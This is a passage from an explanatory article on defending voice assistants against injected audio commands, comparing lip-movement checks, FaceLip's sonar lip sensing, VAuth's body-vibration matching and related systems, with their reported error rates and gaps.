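The researchers then trained TalkNet to separate its internal representations of speech and non-speech more, and to make its representations of sound and picture from the same frame more alike. This raised its score under the joint PGD attack from 48% to 93% on a different selection of clips. Adding attacked examples to the training data raised the score above 99%, with little loss on ordinary video.

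These gains need independent tests with other attacks. Each of the four additions to the training loss helped by itself, giving scores of 74% to 89%, but four of the six possible pairs scored lower than any single addition, at 49% to 68%. This unevenness may mean that some versions of the network only made it harder for this particular attack to find a damaging change.

### What a yes-or-no answer misses

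Suppose the woman from the earlier example is saying "call the nurse" when an ultrasonic loudspeaker injects "open the door". The camera shows her talking, and her voice matches her lip movements, so a program that checks only whether she is speaking will accept the audio. The recogniser may then act on the injected words if they are louder than hers.

An attacker could use a hacked television with a microphone to listen for speech and play a command while someone is talking, or when the user pauses after the wake phrase. Checking the recording frame by frame would let the device discard speech that arrives while the user's mouth is still, such as during that pause, but it wouldn't separate overlapping voices.

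A face on a screen can also fool the check. If a device's camera can see a television and an actor in an advert speaks a command, the actor's lip movements will match the speech. Active speaker detection would correctly identify the actor as the speaker, and the device might accept the command.

### Sensing lips with reflected sound

For *Securing Face Liveness Detection Using Unforgeable Lip Motion Patterns*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) built FaceLip, a system that can tell real lips from a video of lips by using a phone as sonar. The phone's loudspeaker plays three tones between 18 and 21 kHz, which most people can't hear, and its microphone records the echoes.

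The echo from a moving lip changes phase, meaning its peaks arrive slightly earlier or later. At 20 kHz, one wavelength in air is about 17 millimetres. If a lip moves one millimetre towards the phone, the sound's round trip is two millimetres shorter, which shifts the phase by about 42°. The lips on a television screen don't move towards or away from the phone, so they produce no such shift.

The microphone also picks up echoes from the rest of the face, the user's hands and the room. FaceLip multiplies the recording by the original tones, which converts movement into slow changes around zero frequency. Lip movements cause frequency shifts of up to about 40 Hz, while other body movements usually cause shifts of 50 to 200 Hz, so a filter that removes frequencies above 40 Hz removes most of the other movements. Echoes from still objects stay constant, so FaceLip removes them by measuring only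 how the signal changes from moment to moment.

The tones have different random frequencies each time, at least 300 Hz apart. If the frequencies stayed the same, an attacker could record the echoes from a genuine session and play them back. Zhou and colleagues calculate that there are about 2.3 billion combinations. That count treats frequencies one hertz apart as different, so an attacker would have a better chance if frequencies close to the correct ones also worked.

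FaceLip then makes two decisions. For the first, the user speaks a short passcode, such as "4M8R", and a neural network decides whether the echo for each character came from physical lip movement. The user passes this stage if more than half of the characters pass. The network doesn't need examples from that user. In a quiet laboratory, it was correct 97% of the time at its best distance, 22 centimetres.

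FaceLip also checks whether the lips move like the owner's. It measures how the energy in the echoes shifts between frequencies over time and gives these measurements to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. Each person has a separate classifier, trained on their own passcode recordings and on examples from other people.

Zhou and colleagues tested this stage on 430 genuine samples and 430 attack samples, in a study with 44 participants. In the attacks, volunteers wore glasses designed to fool face recognition and imitated the victim's lip movements. They varied the distance from 18 to 26 centimetres and ran tests in a laboratory, a market and a street. They report that accuracy was always over 88% and reached 92.95% with six-character passcodes.

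Because the two groups are the same size, an accuracy of 88% could mean an error rate as high as 24% in either one. The laboratory result is clearer, with an equal error rate of 6.18%. A phone owner who used FaceLip ten times a day at that setting would be wrongly rejected about every two days.

Zhou and colleagues built FaceLip to verify faces, for example when someone unlocks a phone, not to protect transcription. Users can mouth the passcode silently, which the researchers recommend so that nobody overhears it. FaceLip therefore never checks whether the lip movements match any speech the microphone picks up. Its personal classifier also expects a known passcode, but a voice command can contain any words.

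The stage that detects physical lip movement would be more useful for voice commands. It doesn't depend on who is speaking, and it should work in the dark. A device could require the movement and the speech to start and stop together. But the tests only covered distances up to 26 centimetres, so they support using the method on a handheld phone, not on a smart speaker across a kitchen. An injected command could also get through while the user was talking.

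### Matching a voice to the body

*Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) introduced VAuth, which handles injected voice commands by comparing the sound from the assistant's microphone with the vibrations that speaking causes in the wearer's body. A small motion sensor in glasses, an earbud or a necklace picks up these vibrations, and the assistant acts only on sound that matches them.

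The program first filters out movements below 100 Hz, such as breathing and walking, and lines up the two signals. It then finds the moments when the body was vibrating and silences the microphone recording at all other times. This step alone removes a command that arrives while the wearer is quiet.

It then compares the remaining sound piece by piece. It discards pieces shorter than 20 milliseconds, which are too short to be a speech sound, and pieces outside the normal range of voice pitch. It also discards pieces where the timing of the vocal cord pulses differs by more than 25% between the two signals, or where the waveforms are almost unrelated. A classifier makes the final decision from the remaining pieces, and only the matching sound goes to the recogniser. If somebody injects "open the door" while the wearer says "call the nurse", the injected sound should fail these comparisons.

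Eighteen people each spoke 30 commands, both standing still and jogging, with the sensor in all three positions. When they stood still, VAuth accepted more than 97% of genuine commands on average. Feng and colleagues call this the detection accuracy, and it corresponds to a false alarm rate of just under 3% in the terms used for lip checks. At that rate, a household that gives 200 commands a day would have to repeat up to six.

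VAuth wrongly accepted 0.09% of mismatched pairs, in which the vibrations came from one command and the sound from another by the same person. These pairs resemble the same-speaker splices in SyncSpeech, and C-MIND missed 4.1% of those. VAuth has an easier task, because body vibrations preserve the pitch of the voice, which the lips don't show. The recogniser failed to make sensible commands out of the few recordings that VAuth wrongly accepted.

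Longer commands are safer. Feng and colleagues show that if a command has $n$ speech sounds, and a wrong sound has an average similarity of $\mu$ to the vibrations, the chance that the whole command passes a threshold of $\theta$ is at most

$$e^{-2n(\theta-\mu)^2}.$$

With invented values of 0.4 for $\theta$ and 0.1 for $\mu$, the limit is 24% for the eight sounds of "call the nurse" and 0.07% for a command of 40 sounds. The real rate can be much lower. The limit assumes that each sound matches or fails independently of the others.

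The errors affected some users more than others. Two participants spoke more quietly than the rest and had many commands rejected when they wore the necklace. VAuth also accepted fewer commands from a Korean speaker who wore the glasses, which Feng and colleagues attribute to weaker vibrations through the nose. In their tests, an attacker could shake the sensor directly with very loud sound, but only from within about 30 centimetres.

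The next table compares the three approaches. Its entries are inferred from how each method works, not from a shared test. The column for reflected sound assumes a version of FaceLip that checks only for physical lip movement.

| Situation | Camera: is a visible person speaking? | Reflected sound: are real lips moving? | Body vibration: does it match the sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command plays while the user is silent | Reject | Reject | Reject |
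| Command plays while the user is talking | May accept | May accept | Reject |
| Actor on a visible screen speaks the command | May accept | Reject | Reject |
| User speaks, and an attacker adds adversarial audio | Accept | Accept | Probably accept |

In the last row, the user spoke, and the perturbation is too small to disturb the match between voice and vibration. VAuth might still spoil the attack by accident, because it removes frequencies above 4 kHz and cuts out parts of the recording before the recogniser receives it. Feng and colleagues tested a related threat by rebuilding recorded commands from the features that a recogniser uses. The rebuilt sound failed to match the vibrations in 99% of cases. But adversarial audio differs far less from the original voice, so this result doesn't apply to it.

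VAuth's main drawback is that users have to wear a sensor, so visitors and children would need their own. In a survey of 952 Americans who had used voice assistants, 70% were willing to wear at least one version of VAuth after hearing about the attacks.

A smart speaker may be able to detect loudspeakers with the microphones it already has. ArrayID, a system by Meng and colleagues, tells a human mouth from a loudspeaker by comparing how the sound differs between microphones arranged in a ring inside the device. It was 99.84% accurate on their own recordings and 97.78% on another group's. A camera would have to improve on this to be worth adding for replay attacks alone. Electrical injection is harder for such a method to detect because the sound never passes through the air, and Wang and colleagues report that their injected speech fooled several audio-based detectors.

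### Convenience features and security checks

In 2022, Google announced Look and Talk for the Nest Hub Max, a smart speaker with a screen and a camera. Users who turn the feature on can look at the device and speak without saying "Hey Google" first. Google said that the feature combines more than 100 signals, including lip movement, to judge whether someone is addressing the device. It presented the feature as a way to make conversation more natural, not as a defence against injected commands.

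A convenience feature adds a way to start a command, while a security check has to block commands that fail it. If a device also responds to "Hey Google" from any direction, an attacker can play the phrase through a loudspeaker and avoid the lip check. *GhostTalk* exploits a similar gap, since its imitation button press opens the assistant without the usual voice check. A lip check would therefore have to cover every command, however the session began.

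Makers' warnings can also show which kind of feature they are selling. Google's Trusted Voice let Android users unlock a phone by speaking, but Google warned them that it was less secure than a password. Feng and colleagues got past it within five attempts by imitating the owner's voice, even when the imitator and owner were of different sexes.

FaceLip and VAuth are research prototypes, and the studies of them don't show whether any assistant, car or headset on sale in late 2026 refuses commands when the user's lips aren't moving. A manufacturer claiming this kind of protection would need to publish how often its device refuses genuine commands and how often it accepts injected ones, including those that arrive while the user is talking.
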